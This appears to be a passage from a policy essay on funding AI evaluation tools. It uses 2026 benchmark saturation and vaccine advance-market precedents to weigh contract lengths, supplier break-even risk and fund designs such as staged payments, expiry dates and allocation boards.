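New AI models can soon make a product obsolete even when the supplier delivers exactly what the contract asks for. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like tasks that people can solve without instructions. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of the FrontierMath collection. The ARC Prize Foundation published the ARC-AGI-3 scores in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026), and QbitAI reported the FrontierMath Tier 4 scores in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

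| Test | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026, at release | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 24 July 2026 | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 3 September 2026 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025, at launch | About 5% (best model) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The two FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected errors in the problems between the two tests. But by September, Epoch considered the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table come from runs with the foundation's standard software. On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory of the task.

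A similar pace would be costly for the supplier of the biological-risk suite, which expected to sell 25 runs a year for three years. If the suite stopped being useful after six months, the supplier would sell about 12 runs and need an 88 percent chance of passing the acceptance test to break even, compared with 37 percent if it sold all 75. If the suite lasted 14 months, the supplier would sell about 29 runs and need a 64 percent chance.

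The fund could make up for a short life by paying a higher price, but to earn as much from 12 runs as from 75, the supplier would have to charge nearly $1 million a run instead of $200,000.

Buying a test that the supplier keeps up to date would probably be cheaper. At the original price, another six months of use would earn the supplier about $1.8 million after running costs, so it has reason to write new tasks whenever they cost less than that. If they cost more, the fund could pay the difference. A three-year contract is reasonable for a test maintained this way, but a one-year contract with an option to renew seems safer for a fixed set of questions. The pneumococcal vaccine contracts could run for ten years because vaccines do not usually become useless within months.

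Not every test will become outdated this fast. ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath measure abilities that developers are trying hard to improve, but a test of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests may stay useful for longer. The first high score on a dangerous-capability test is also an important warning, even if later runs add little information.

### Fixing the total and leaving the allocation open

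A donor can put $100 million in trust for AI evaluation without deciding at the start which tools to buy. Unlike with a revocable pledge, the donor can't later take the money back, but suppliers still need to know how much of it they can expect to receive. Four common designs leave different things uncertain.

| Design | What the fund can change | What the supplier can no longer count on |
|---|---|---|
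| Staged payments | Who receives the next stage | Money to finish the project |
| Scheduled revision | The requirements, on set dates | That work begun today will still qualify |
| Expiry date | Where unspent money goes after the deadline | Payment for a late success |
| Independent allocation board | How it divides the money among methods and suppliers | Any payment before the board signs a contract |

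With staged payments, the fund in the earlier example would pay each team $10 million and give the remaining $80 million to the one whose method worked. Each team is sure of only the $10 million, so it would be rash to hire everyone on three-year contracts. Before either team starts, the fund should publish the test that will decide between them. It could also promise the losing team paid notice. Six months' pay for a team with an annual payroll of $4 million would cost $2 million, or 2 percent of the fund.

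Scheduled revision is harder for AI tests than for vaccines. Under the 2005 proposal, an independent committee could relax the requirements to accept a useful vaccine that narrowly missed them, but could not normally make them stricter. That rule protects vaccine suppliers at little cost to donors. An AI fund with the same rule might have to buy a test that the newest models already pass.

The fund could tie the requirement to AI progress, for example by requiring that the best model available on delivery score below 30 percent. The supplier then bears the risk that models improve too fast. Suppose the supplier spends $6 million and has a 60 percent chance of building a good suite, but also faces a 25 percent chance that a new model reaches 30 percent before delivery. Its chance of being paid falls to 45 percent, and the income it needs after running costs to break even on average rises from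 $10 million to $13.3 million. If the fund instead uses the best model available when the supplier registers its project, the fund bears that risk.

Some vaccine companies also wanted to consult the committee during development, much as drug companies consult the US Food and Drug Administration before their main trials. This would help a supplier judge whether its work was likely to qualify, without changing the requirements.

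Expiry dates free money for other uses but penalise slow projects. Suppose a team has a 60 percent chance of completing a $30 million tool eventually, but only a 42 percent chance of doing so within three years. A three-year limit raises the payment it needs to break even from $50 million to about $71 million. Under the 2005 proposal, sponsors might have to wait 20 years before giving notice that they were ending the offer, which would then stay open for another ten. AI funders could not sensibly wait that long, but they could include a notice period so that teams close to finishing still had a chance to be paid.

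The proposal also let sponsors leave early if the need for a vaccine largely disappeared, for example because the disease burden had fallen by more than half. To prevent abuse, the independent committee would make that decision, perhaps by a three-quarters vote, and companies could challenge it in court. An AI fund could set a similar trigger, such as two successive leading models scoring above 95 percent on the test it had planned to buy.

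An allocation board keeps the most options open but gives suppliers the least certainty. The vaccine committee is only a partial precedent, because its job was to apply rules that companies had already seen, whereas an allocation board would choose what to fund. Some of the committee's safeguards would still be useful, such as an operating budget that sponsors could not control and a membership that included vaccine scientists, lawyers, global health experts and people who had worked in industry.

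A board also needs people who can choose well, and only a few dozen people now make AI safety grants. Hazell notes that grantmakers recruit founders and develop new projects as well as judge proposals, so postponing these decisions does not make them easier. The board can give suppliers more certainty by committing a set amount each year, say $30 million, and treating every signed contract as final. Suppliers without a contract would then at least know how much money was left and when the board would next decide.
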